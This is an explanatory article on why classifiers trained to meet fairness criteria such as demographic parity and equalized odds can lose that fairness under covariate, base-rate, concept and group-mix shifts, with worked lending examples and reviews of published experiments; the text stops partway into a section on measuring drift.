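# Why classifiers trained to be fair can lose their fairness when the population changes

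## Fairness criteria, fairness training and the kinds of distribution shift

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually after learning from past cases with known outcomes. Lenders use classifiers to decide on loans, hospitals to flag patients at risk of a disease, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. A classifier can be accurate overall and still treat one ethnic group or sex worse than another, so researchers have developed numerical fairness criteria and ways to make classifiers meet them. A fairness-trained classifier is one whose developers adjusted its data, training objective or decision thresholds to meet such a criterion. Developers can check the criterion only on the data they have. When the classifier is used on other people, the equality found in that data can fail to hold, even if the model has not changed.

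### One lender, two groups

For example, a lender might use a model to score each application by the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, and approve everyone whose score is above a threshold. Approval is the positive prediction and repayment is the positive outcome. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B. These groups are protected, meaning they differ in an attribute, such as race or sex, that should not affect the decision. A thousand people from each group apply, and the example assumes the lender can learn whether each of them would repay if given a loan.

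| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and gets the loan | 720 | 540 |
| Would default, and gets the loan | 60 | 120 |
| Base rate | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 78% | 66% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92% | 82% |

The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, and the selection rate is the share that the lender approves. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get the loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get it. The false positive share, which is easily confused with the false positive rate, is the number of defaulters who get the loan divided by the number of people in the whole group. Here the false positive rates are equal, but the false positive share is 6% in group A and 12% in group B because the share of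 people who would default is twice as high in B.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. The lender fails it because its two selection rates differ by 12 percentage points, a difference called the parity gap. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the lender satisfies it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion and a looser version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. The lender fails this too, because 82% repay in one group and 92% in the other.

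That mixed result follows from how the criteria are defined. When base rates differ between groups, a model with equalized odds can reach demographic parity only by approving defaulters at the same rate as repayers, and predictive parity only by never approving a defaulter. Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved results of this kind, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws the usual conclusion that practitioners have to choose among the criteria.

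Which criterion to use is contested. Demographic parity is close to the legal idea of indirect discrimination, and checking it doesn't require knowing who repaid. But Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by picking good risks in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They also point out that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Equalized odds avoids both problems but assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate. Those outcomes can be biased, and they take a long time to collect. The credit data that Hardt and colleagues analyzed counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

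The criteria also differ in how much they reduce a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to calculate the profit of a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so auditors need a cut-off. The best-known is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the less favored group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. It measures demographic parity as a ratio instead of a difference, and the two measures can give different results. The lender in the table passes, since 66 divided by 78 is 0.85. If it had approved 22% of group A and 10% of group B, the parity gap would still be 12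 points, but the ratio would be 0.45 and the lender would fail. A lender that becomes stricter with everybody can therefore start to fail the four-fifths rule while its parity gap stays the same. Ferrara describes fixed thresholds like this as often arbitrary.

### Where fairness enters the training

Developers can intervene before training (pre-processing), during it (in-processing) or after it (post-processing). Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) use these standard names in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*.

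Reweighing is a pre-processing method, and Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, explain it with ten job applicants. Four of the five men got the job and two of the five women. If sex and hiring were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each of them receives a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. In general, a person from group $s$ with outcome $c$ receives the weight

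$$W(s,c)=\frac{N(s)\,N(c)}{N\,N(s,c)},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other terms count the people in it with that group, that outcome, or both. Unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, three fifths of each sex count as hired, and an ordinary learning algorithm can take over from there. The weights equalize the outcomes in the data, which is a different thing from equalizing the predictions. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a classifier trained on such data is likely to discriminate less. The weights also belong to these ten people. Had a third woman got the job, the weight for successful women would be 1.17.

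In-processing changes what the training minimizes. A typical objective adds a penalty for the parity gap to the ordinary prediction error:

$$\text{error}(w)+\lambda\left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A} f_w(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B} f_w(x_i)\right|.$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the score of applicant $i$ under model parameters $w$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of training applicants in each group, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. Both averages run over the training sample. A similar method replaces the penalty with a hard constraint, such as a maximum gap. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) treats that problem as a game in which one player adjusts the model's parameters and the other raises the weight on whichever constraint the model still violates. In the usual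 form of the game, the second player measures violations on the training sample too.

Post-processing adjusts the decision thresholds without changing the trained model. To approve 70% of each group, the lender sets each group's threshold at the 30th percentile of that group's scores in the training sample. If the thresholds are 0.62 for group A and 0.55 for group B, the lender keeps using them even if next year's scores are distributed differently. Equalized odds takes more work because one threshold per group can seldom match two error rates across groups at once. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds for each group. Applicants above the upper threshold get the loan, those below the lower one do not, and those in between are approved at random with a set probability. To set these thresholds, the lender needs the joint distribution of scores, outcomes and groups in the population, which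 in practice it estimates from a sample.

Reweighing works with almost any learning algorithm, and the finished classifier doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, but Ferrara warns that altering the data can destroy patterns with predictive value. In-processing typically gives the best tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, but it limits the developer to particular kinds of model. Thresholds are the easiest to add to a system already in use, but the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision, and the law may not allow that. In all three families, fairness depends on numbers fitted to the training sample, whether those are frequencies, averages or percentiles.

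### Fresh data from the same population

A classifier can lose some of its fairness on new data even if the population never changes. A training sample is a random draw, so a model that equalizes the groups in it is partly fitting chance features of that sample. Cotter and colleagues measured the effect on standard datasets, averaging over 100 runs. In Communities and Crime, the task is to predict which US communities have high crime rates. They required that none of eight groups of communities, defined by racial composition, have a false positive rate above the overall rate. The largest violation was zero on the 1,459 training examples and 0.022 on new ones. On Adult, a census dataset with 32,561 training records, the constraint violation was zero in training and 0.011 on new data.

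Their remedy was to fit the model on one half of the data and enforce the constraints on the other. This removed the violation on fresh Communities and Crime data and cut it to 0.005 on Adult, but the error rate on fresh data rose from 17.3% to 19.9% on Communities and Crime and from 15.6% to 16.9% on Adult.

More data usually helps too, though not with every method. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, and measured the parity gap between men and women on data the networks had not seen. With a penalty method called DiffDP, the gap was 0.056 after training on 250 cases and 0.026 after training on 2,500. With a different penalty, it stayed near 0.10 at every sample size, but drawing half of each training batch from each sex reduced it to 0.008 at 2,500 cases.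 According to a theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), a parity gap measured on training data carries over to the population the data came from if the fitted model does not depend too closely on the particular sample and neither group is extremely small.

None of this is drift, and it is worth keeping the two apart. The parity gap that a classifier shows in a new population is a sum:

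$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}}=\text{gap}_{\text{sample}}+(\text{gap}_{\text{old}}-\text{gap}_{\text{sample}})+(\text{gap}_{\text{new}}-\text{gap}_{\text{old}}).$$

The middle term arises whenever a classifier learns from a sample. Developers can estimate it by testing on held-out data from the old population and shrink it by collecting more data of the same kind. The last term is the effect of the change in population, and collecting more old data will not shrink it. If someone reports a gap of zero in training and 3 points two years later, with no held-out figure from the first year, readers cannot tell how much of the 3 points comes from the change in population.

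The later measurement is also noisy. If a lender approves 70% of both groups and an auditor samples 200 people from each, the measured parity gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points. With 20,000 from each, the standard error is under half a point. Ferrara likewise complains that, in audits of small subgroups, standard measures often flag violations that are essentially noise.

### Four ways a population can change

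Most fairness methods rely on the assumption that the people a classifier is used on resemble the people it was trained on. Distribution shift is any departure from this, and is usually called drift when it happens over time. Fairness drift is a change over time in a fairness measure of a deployed system, and it can be an improvement. In the definitions below, which largely follow Barrainkua and colleagues, $X$ is the contents of an application, $A$ is the applicant's group and $Y$ is repayment. The kinds of shift differ in which probabilities change and which stay the same.

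In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the chance of each outcome for a given input and group, $P(Y\mid X,A)$, stays the same. For example, the lender might start advertising to students. More applicants would then have short credit histories, but people with a given income and credit history would repay as often as before.

In base-rate shift, often called label shift or prior probability shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y,A)$, how a typical repayer or defaulter looks on paper, does not. For example, if a rival lender closes and its riskier customers come over, the share of applicants who would repay might drop from 80% to 70%, while repayers and defaulters each look the same as before. The important case for fairness is when the groups' base rates change by different amounts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan,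 2026) studies this case and mentions economic conditions that raise defaults more in one group than in another. A recession may be a doubtful example, though, because people who default after just losing a good job might not look like earlier defaulters.

Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X,A)$ itself. For example, after interest rates rise, an applicant with a given income and debt may default more often than the same applicant would have two years earlier. A base-rate shift also changes this probability, by Bayes' rule, but the new base rates fully determine that change. In a concept shift, the relation between application and repayment can change in any way, and the old data cannot be used to predict how.

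Group-mix shift is a change in $P(A)$ while the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, the lender opens branches in a new district and group B grows from 20% to 40% of applicants, but applicants in each group have the same kinds of files and repay at the same rates as before.

These pure cases are idealizations. Barrainkua and colleagues say that most shifts in real settings are compound. In a downturn, for example, a lender sees incomes fall, more people default, a steady job stop predicting what it used to, and different people apply for credit. The pure cases are still useful because each one holds something fixed, which makes it possible to work out which fairness criteria still hold after the shift.

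That is also why the field's loose terminology matters. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey, defines covariate shift as any change in the inputs, with no condition on the outcomes. A method proved safe under the narrow definition is not guaranteed to be safe under this broader one. "Demographic shift", the common name for group-mix shift, also has more than one definition. Asiaee and Aryan use it for a change in group proportions while everything within each group stays the same. The 2024 survey drops that condition and includes the arrival of a group absent from the training data, for which the lender would have no fitted threshold. It also adds "dependence shift", a change in how strongly outcomes are associated with group membership, which overlaps with base rates changing by different amounts in different groups.

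## Why a fixed classifier's fairness depends on who is being classified

A fixed classifier gives the same decision on the same application every year. Its selection rate can still change, because a selection rate is an average of those decisions over the people who apply. For group $a$ it is

$$\text{SR}_a=\sum_x f(x,a)\,P(x\mid a).$$

Here $f(x,a)$ is 1 if the lender approves application $x$ from a member of group $a$ and 0 if it declines, and $P(x\mid a)$ is the share of the group's applications that look like $x$. Drift changes $P(x\mid a)$ but not $f$. If the kinds of application that the lender approves fall from 50% to 45% of group B's applications, group B's selection rate drops by 5 percentage points even though the model is the same.

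Demographic parity means that this sum is the same for both groups. Fairness training adjusts $f$ until the two averages match on the training data, but the groups' applications can still be very different. Group A might reach its 50% mostly through high incomes and group B mostly through long credit histories. If incomes or credit histories then change, the two averages can diverge.

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved that parity can fail almost completely for any classifier that does not give everybody the same answer. If a lender approves some possible applicants and declines others, there is always someone in group A who gets one answer and someone in group B who gets the opposite one. In a population where everyone in A resembles the first person and everyone in B resembles the second, the lender approves all of one group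 and none of the other. Lechner and colleagues also proved a similar result for equalized odds that applies to every non-constant classifier except one that is always right or always wrong.

The proofs rule out a guarantee of fairness that holds for every future population, so any useful guarantee has to assume limits on how the population can change. The proofs rely on artificial populations, so they don't show what a lender should expect in an ordinary year.

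### When one group's base rate changes

Everyone in a group either would repay or would default, so the average splits into two parts. Writing $\pi_a$ for the base rate and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, Asiaee and Aryan get

$$\text{SR}_a=\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a=\text{FPR}_a+\pi_a\,(\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a).$$

In a pure base-rate shift, the share of repayers in a group changes, but repayers and defaulters each look as they did before. A fixed model therefore approves the same share of each, so TPR and FPR don't change. The selection rate does change, because it depends on the share of repayers. It rises by TPR − FPR points for each point the base rate rises.

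The share of approved applicants who repay, also called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the base rate too:

$$\text{PPV}_a=\frac{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a}{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a}.$$

Suppose a lender starts with two groups whose rates are all the same, and then group B's base rate falls from 50% to 30%.

| | Both groups before, and group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
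| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 63% |
| False positive share | 10% | 14% |

The selection rates were equal at first, but their ratio is now 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Predictive parity has also failed, while equalized odds still holds exactly. The false positive share has risen in group B only because the group now has more defaulters. An auditor who mistook this share for the false positive rate would conclude that the model had started treating those defaulters differently.

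The model may not be to blame for the lost parity, since even a perfect classifier would now select 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.60. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) restates the known limit that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. After the change in this example, the error rates of any classifier with parity must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

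A lender that approved people by tossing a coin would have equal TPR and FPR, so by the formula, changes in base rates would not affect its selection rates. The better a model separates repayers from defaulters, the larger TPR − FPR is, and the more its selection rates move when base rates change. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a direct tradeoff between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer, and uses TPR − FPR to bound how much parity a classifier can lose.

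A fall in the base rate lowers predictive value more when the base rate is already low. With the same TPR of 80% and FPR of 20%, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 45% lowers the predictive value from 80% to 77%. A fall from 10% to 5% lowers it from 31% to 17%, while the selection rate drops by only 3 points. When the positive outcome is rare, as with many diseases, groups can therefore end up with very different predictive values even though selection rates hardly change.

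### When everyone's scores drop by the same amount

Parity can also fail when both groups change in the same way. Suppose scores are normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The lender sets its thresholds to approve the top 30% of each group, which puts them 0.52 above the mean in A and 1.05 above the mean in B. Then every applicant's score drops by 0.3.

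The thresholds are now 0.82 above the mean in group A and 1.35 above it in group B. In each group's own standard deviations, these distances are 0.82 and 0.67, so the lender approves 20.5% of group A and 25% of group B. Group A loses more because its scores are less spread out, so more of its members were just above the threshold. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.82, which still passes the four-fifths rule. If scores had dropped by 0.5, the lender would have approved 15.3% and 21.9%, and the ratio would have been 0.70, which fails.

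Raising both thresholds by 0.3 would have had the same effect as the drop in scores. A lender that raises both thresholds by the same amount can therefore lose parity even if the population doesn't drift.

Group differences in two features can also cancel in the training data but not in a later population. For example, a scorecard might add points for income to points for years at the same address. Group A averages 60 points for income and 30 for address, and group B averages 50 and 40, so both average 90 in total. If total scores are normal with a standard deviation of 20 in each group, a threshold of 90 approves half of each. If group B's incomes then rise enough to add 5 points to everyone in that group, the income gap halves and group B averages 95. At the same threshold, the lender now approves 60% of group B and 50% of group A. The classifier loses parity even though incomes have become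 more equal, because the smaller income gap no longer offsets group B's advantage in address points.

Researchers can find these offsets with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) treat the features as players and divide the gap between two groups among them. They point out that positive and negative contributions can cancel to zero. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) has an earlier version of the idea, which also handles differences in selection between people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as occupation. A lender that found contributions of +8 and −8 points behind a gap of zero would know which features to watch, though the contributions describe only the population in which it computed them.

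Checking each feature separately is not enough, however. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states in a lemma that equal model outputs across groups neither imply nor follow from equal contributions by each feature. The scorecard above has equal outputs and unequal contributions. To see how equal contributions can produce unequal outputs, suppose two features each add or subtract one point, with equal probability, in both groups. In group A the features always agree, so half the members total +2 and half −2. In group B they always disagree, so everyone totals 0. A lender that requires at least 1 point approves half of group A and nobody in group B. So a change in the correlation between two features in one group can break parity, even if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

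### Which criteria survive which shift

A pure shift does not affect a fairness criterion that depends only on what the shift holds fixed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, express this as conditional independence from $S$, which records whether a person belongs to the old population or the new one. The parity gap stays the same if $X\perp S\mid A$, meaning that applications within each group have the same distribution in both populations. The gap in equalized odds stays the same if $X\perp S\mid Y,A$, meaning that this holds separately for the people in each group who repay and for those who default. Schrouff and colleagues give no condition for predictive parity, but one follows from its definition. If $\hat Y$ is the lender's decision, it is enough that $Y\perp S\mid \hat Y,A$,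 meaning that within each group, the repayment rate among approved applicants is the same in both populations, and so is the rate among declined applicants.

In the table, concept shift leaves the applications themselves as they were.

| Criterion | Carries over if | Covariate shift | Base-rate shift | Concept shift | Group-mix shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $X\perp S\mid A$ | Can fail: applications change within groups | Can fail: the number of repayers changes | Survives: outcomes play no part in it | Survives |
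| Equalized odds | $X\perp S\mid Y,A$ | Can fail: repayers and defaulters look different | Survives: each looks as before | Can fail: different people repay | Survives |
| Predictive parity | $Y\perp S\mid \hat Y,A$ | Can fail: the mix of approved people changes | Can fail: approved people include more or fewer defaulters | Can fail: approved people repay more or less often | Survives |

The conditions are sufficient for a criterion to carry over, but not necessary. For example, if two groups have identical rates and their base rates fall by the same amount, all three criteria still hold.

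Covariate shift is the least safe column because all three criteria average over applications, so they can change even when the model is as right or wrong about each application as it was before. Suppose that in both groups, half of the repayers have long credit histories and half have short ones. The lender approves 95% of the repayers with long histories and 65% of those with short histories, so both groups have a true positive rate of 80%. If the lender then advertises to students and the share with short histories rises to 80% among group B's repayers, group B's true positive rate falls to 71%, even though no one's chance of repaying has changed and the lender treats each type of application as it did before.

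Concept shift has the opposite pattern. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that using a model can cause this shift. Institutions often build a model to help them change the outcome it predicts. For instance, a hospital that predicts complications treats the patients at risk, and then fewer of them have complications. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that only the decisions made about people change, not the people themselves. They prove that selection rates then stay the same, while predictive values and error rates generally change.

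One simulated example concerns loans and home ownership. The model predicts from income alone whether an applicant will become a homeowner, so its predictions are at first equally reliable for both sexes. It predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners. When 30% of these applicants receive a loan, about 45% become homeowners under the example's assumptions, so 55% of the negative predictions are right. Suppose loan officers who use the model then try to be fairer by raising the approval rate to 80% for low-income applicants of one sex. About 71% of those applicants become homeowners, so only 29% of the negative predictions about them are right. The figure for the other sex is still 55%, so the change in approvals has made the model less fair by this measure.

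Demographic parity still holds after a concept shift because it does not depend on outcomes. This is little reassurance, because it would hold just as well if the model's predictions no longer had any relation to those outcomes.

### When the mix of groups changes

All three criteria survive a pure group-mix shift because they compare rates within groups, and the size of a group does not affect a rate within it. What does change is the overall selection rate. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, write it as

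$$\text{SR}=\text{SR}_A+p\,(\text{SR}_B-\text{SR}_A),$$

where $p$ is group B's share of the population. This is constant in $p$ only if the two selection rates are equal. Taturyan and colleagues turn that into a definition of fairness: a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall selection rate does not depend on the mix of groups. If a lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, its overall rate can fall anywhere between those figures, while the parity gap is 40 points throughout.

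Lechner and colleagues blur this distinction when they illustrate the fragility of parity with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. The different ratio would not break parity by itself, but parity breaks if the branch's applicants have different files from members of their own group in the training set.

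In practice, a group seldom grows or shrinks without changing in other ways. Barrainkua and colleagues mention the European Union's non-native population, which has changed considerably through the refugee crisis and internal migration. A lender that compares natives with non-natives would see more applications from non-natives, but the new arrivals would probably have shorter local credit histories than people who came twenty years ago. The last column of the table would then no longer apply, because the group itself would have changed.

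Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants under 30 and 80% of older ones, regardless of sex, and an auditor compares approval rates for men and women. If half the applicants of each sex are under 30, the lender approves 60% of men and 60% of women. Then the share of women applicants who are under 30 rises to 70%. Women's approval rate falls to 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, while men's stays at 60%, which creates a parity gap of 8 points. If the auditor compared men and women of the same age, the gap would still be zero.

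Equalized odds can fail in the same way if young repayers are approved less often than older ones. A criterion is safe from changes in the age mix only if young women, older women, young men and older men all have the same rate. Few developers could enforce this for every attribute whose mix might change, because each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, and many subgroups contain too few people to measure their rates.

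### Why parity cannot generally hold under two sets of base rates

Asiaee and Aryan prove a stronger result for base-rate shift, which is that a useful classifier will generally not satisfy demographic parity both before and after the groups' base rates change, no matter how the developer obtained parity. Here $d_a=\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a$ measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters in group $a$, and a prime marks the new base rates.

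1. Parity before the change means $\text{FPR}_A+\pi_A d_A=\text{FPR}_B+\pi_B d_B$.
2. Repayers and defaulters look the same as before, so the error rates do not change. Parity afterwards means $\text{FPR}_A+\pi'_A d_A=\text{FPR}_B+\pi'_B d_B$.
3. Subtracting one line from the other removes the false positive rates and leaves

$$(\pi'_A-\pi_A)\,d_A=(\pi'_B-\pi_B)\,d_B.$$

A classifier that starts with parity keeps it only if this equation holds. One way to satisfy it is to have a useless model, with $d_A=d_B=0$. If the model works in both groups and both base rates change, the equation becomes the ratio that Asiaee and Aryan give as their equation 19:

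$$\frac{\pi'_A-\pi_A}{\pi'_B-\pi_B}=\frac{d_B}{d_A}.$$

So if the model does better than chance in both groups, the base rates must change in the same direction, and they must change more in the group where the model separates people less well. The ratio does not cover one further exception, because it would involve dividing by zero. The model can be useless in one group and useful in the other, as long as the base rate changes only in the group where it is useless.

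Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity is preserved if every group's base rate changes by the same proportion. This does not follow from their equation and is false in general. Suppose the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in group A, and 90% and 10% in group B. With base rates of 50%, it selects 50% of each group. If both base rates fall to 30%, it selects 38% of group A and 34% of group B, so parity is lost even though the base rates fell by the same number of points and the same proportion. Parity would have held if group B's base rate had fallen only to 35%, since 20 × 0.6 = 15 × 0.8.

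Real base rates would satisfy such an equation only by coincidence. But the theorem concerns exact equality, and auditors test only for approximate equality, so the size of the gap matters more. If the groups start at parity, the new gap is the difference between the two sides of the equation. If the model has $d=0.6$ in both groups and one base rate falls by 2 points, the gap is 1.2 points, which most auditors could not distinguish from noise.

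When a model selects fewer people, a smaller change in base rates can make it fail the four-fifths rule. In the first example, where the lender approved half of each group, group B's base rate would have to fall by almost 17 points before the lender failed the rule. A model with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, used where 10% of each group has the positive outcome, selects 12.5% of each group. It would fail the rule if one group's base rate fell by about 3.3 points.

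A similar result holds for predictive parity. The odds that an approved applicant repays equal the group's base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. So if a model starts with predictive parity and makes both kinds of error, it keeps predictive parity only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups. Equal likelihood ratios alone are not enough to preserve it, although Asiaee and Aryan list them as an exception to their version of the theorem. In the first example, the likelihood ratio was 4 in both groups, and the predictive values still diverged to 80% and 63%.

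Parikh and colleagues tested the contrast between demographic parity and equalized odds on models trained for fairness. Their method changes how a model represents people internally. One version makes the two groups' representations indistinguishable overall, which implies demographic parity. The other makes them indistinguishable among people with the same outcome, which implies equalized odds. They trained both versions on data in which the groups had equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates.

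| Model trained for | Measure | Gap with equal base rates | Gap at the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Demographic parity | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Equalized odds | Equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Equalized odds | Demographic parity | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The model trained for equalized odds kept equalized odds but lost more parity than the model trained for parity. The formula suggests that the parity-trained model's selection rates changed less because it was probably worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. Parikh and colleagues created the shift by removing positive cases from one group, which left the features of the remaining people unchanged. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra on trained models, but it cannot show how often real drift takes this form.

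The theorem assumes that next year's repayers and defaulters in each group will look like last year's. The formula for the selection rate always holds, but last year's TPR and FPR can predict next year's rate only if this is true. The assumption can fail even in cases that researchers offer as typical. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a disease might become more common in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. Such criteria would probably add patients the old ones missed, such as those with milder or less familiar symptoms. If the model is worse at recognizing these patients, the group's true positive rate falls, and equalized odds fails along with parity.

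Checking the assumption requires recorded outcomes from the new population. These outcomes arrive late, and a lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid.

Where outcomes are available, researchers can test which parts of the data have changed. Schrouff and colleagues did this for a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The model, which was not trained for fairness, was trained on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states and then tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia, so the comparison is between places rather than years. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point in the US data and 13 points in the Colombian data.

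To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two populations one step at a time, reweighting the data at each step so that differences they had already found could not account for new ones. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The photographs differed too, even when patients also had the same condition. In one subgroup of older women, for example, the typical case had five images in Colombia and three in the United States. The shift combined several kinds of change, and it met none of the conditions that would have guaranteed that the classifier stayed fair.

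## Experiments with added, recorded and simulated drift

The algebra covers pure shifts, but real shifts are mixed, so researchers have also trained classifiers for fairness and tested them on data that had changed. Some train on data from an early period and test on data from later ones, which gives drift of a realistic size but mixes several causes. Others alter a dataset by formula, so they know what they changed, but they have to choose the size of the change themselves. In a simulation, researchers can also let the classifier's decisions affect who applies next, but the results then depend on how they assume people respond.

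### Seven fairness algorithms on later data

In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) tested seven fairness algorithms and four ordinary algorithms on five datasets, using ten fairness measures. They trained every model on the earliest data and tested it on two later sets without retraining.

| Dataset | Records | Groups differ in | Prediction | Source of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
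| University course NWF | 1,427 | Citizenship | Pass or fail | Dated records, 2015 to 2020 |
| University course ITF | 1,246 | Citizenship | Pass or fail | Dated records, 2015 to 2020 |
| Bank fraud | 319,672 | Age | Fraud or not | Synthetic records based on eight months of real bank data |
| Adult | 45,063 | Sex | Income above $50,000 | Added by formula |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | Reoffending within two years | Added by formula |

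Only the two courses have real records with real dates. Both are compulsory science and technology courses at an Australian university, and the inputs include counts of students' actions on its online learning platform. The paper gives both 2016 and 2017 as the last year of the training data. The last test year was 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The seven algorithms cover all the stages at which developers can intervene. Three change the data before training, by dropping the protected attribute, by reweighing people, or by adjusting the inputs until both groups have similar distributions (the Disparate Impact Remover). Two work during training. One, the Prejudice Remover, penalizes predictions that depend on group membership, and the other penalizes the model when a second model can predict a person's group from the first model's output. The last two change the finished model's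 decisions to bring error rates closer together. Deho and colleagues combined each of the five methods that work before or after training with each of the four ordinary algorithms, which, with the two in-training methods, gave them 22 fairness-trained models.

None of the 22 kept both its fairness and its predictive performance across all the datasets and measures. This standard is demanding because the ten measures include criteria that conflict when base rates differ. A model built for demographic parity would fail some of them even without drift.

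In the ITF course, Deho and colleagues applied the Disparate Impact Remover and then trained XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. This model had the worst parity gap of all the models compared, both on data from the training period and in the next period, but in 2020 it had the best. Someone choosing a model on the early data would have rejected the one that was later the fairest. However, this model did not have parity to begin with, and its fairness improved over time.

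The Prejudice Remover did best overall. On the bank fraud data, its gap in equalized odds stayed close to zero in all three periods. But this was an easy test, because the two age groups had equal base rates and the four most important inputs hardly drifted. The evidence is inconsistent on which family of methods is most robust. Deho and colleagues found that methods that work during training were somewhat more robust, but methods applied after training did better in an earlier comparison by Islam and colleagues, which Deho and colleagues cite.

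Some of the differences between models were not caused by drift. When Deho and colleagues trained different algorithms on the same adjusted bank data, one model discriminated against the disadvantaged group and another discriminated in its favor, already in the first period.

The student results are also noisy. If enrollment was about the same every year, around 240 of the 1,427 NWF students took the course in 2020. If half of them belonged to each group and the model predicted a pass for 70%, the measured parity gap would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and more if one group was much smaller. Deho and colleagues trained each model on 200 random resamples of the early data, but they always tested on the same later students. Their error bars therefore show how much the results depend on the training sample, but not how much they would differ with another 240 students.

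Another weakness is the assumption that only the inputs changed, meaning that a student with a given record of online activity was as likely to pass in 2020 as in 2016. Deho and colleagues had too little data to check this, and the pandemic makes it doubtful, because logging in ten times a week may mean something different when a course moves online. The parity results don't depend on the assumption, but most of the other measures do. The largest gap in the NWF course, 28 points, was in how often the model's negative predictions were right, a measure that a concept shift can change.

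The drift added to Adult and COMPAS has a similar problem. Deho and colleagues shifted the most important inputs by up to about three times each input's average. An input that averages 40 could therefore shift by about 120, which is more than most populations would go through in decades. If people kept their recorded outcomes while their inputs changed, as the description suggests, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed too. These tests can show that a model can lose its fairness, but not how likely that is in practice.

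### Why the amount of drift is a poor guide

Deho and colleagues also asked whether drift in the inputs predicts unfairness. They measured drift with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the share of people with a "yes" for a yes-or-no input rises from 50% to 62%, the distance is about 0.10, the level they counted as significant. They calculated the distance for each group, took the difference between groups, and averaged that difference over the six most important inputs.

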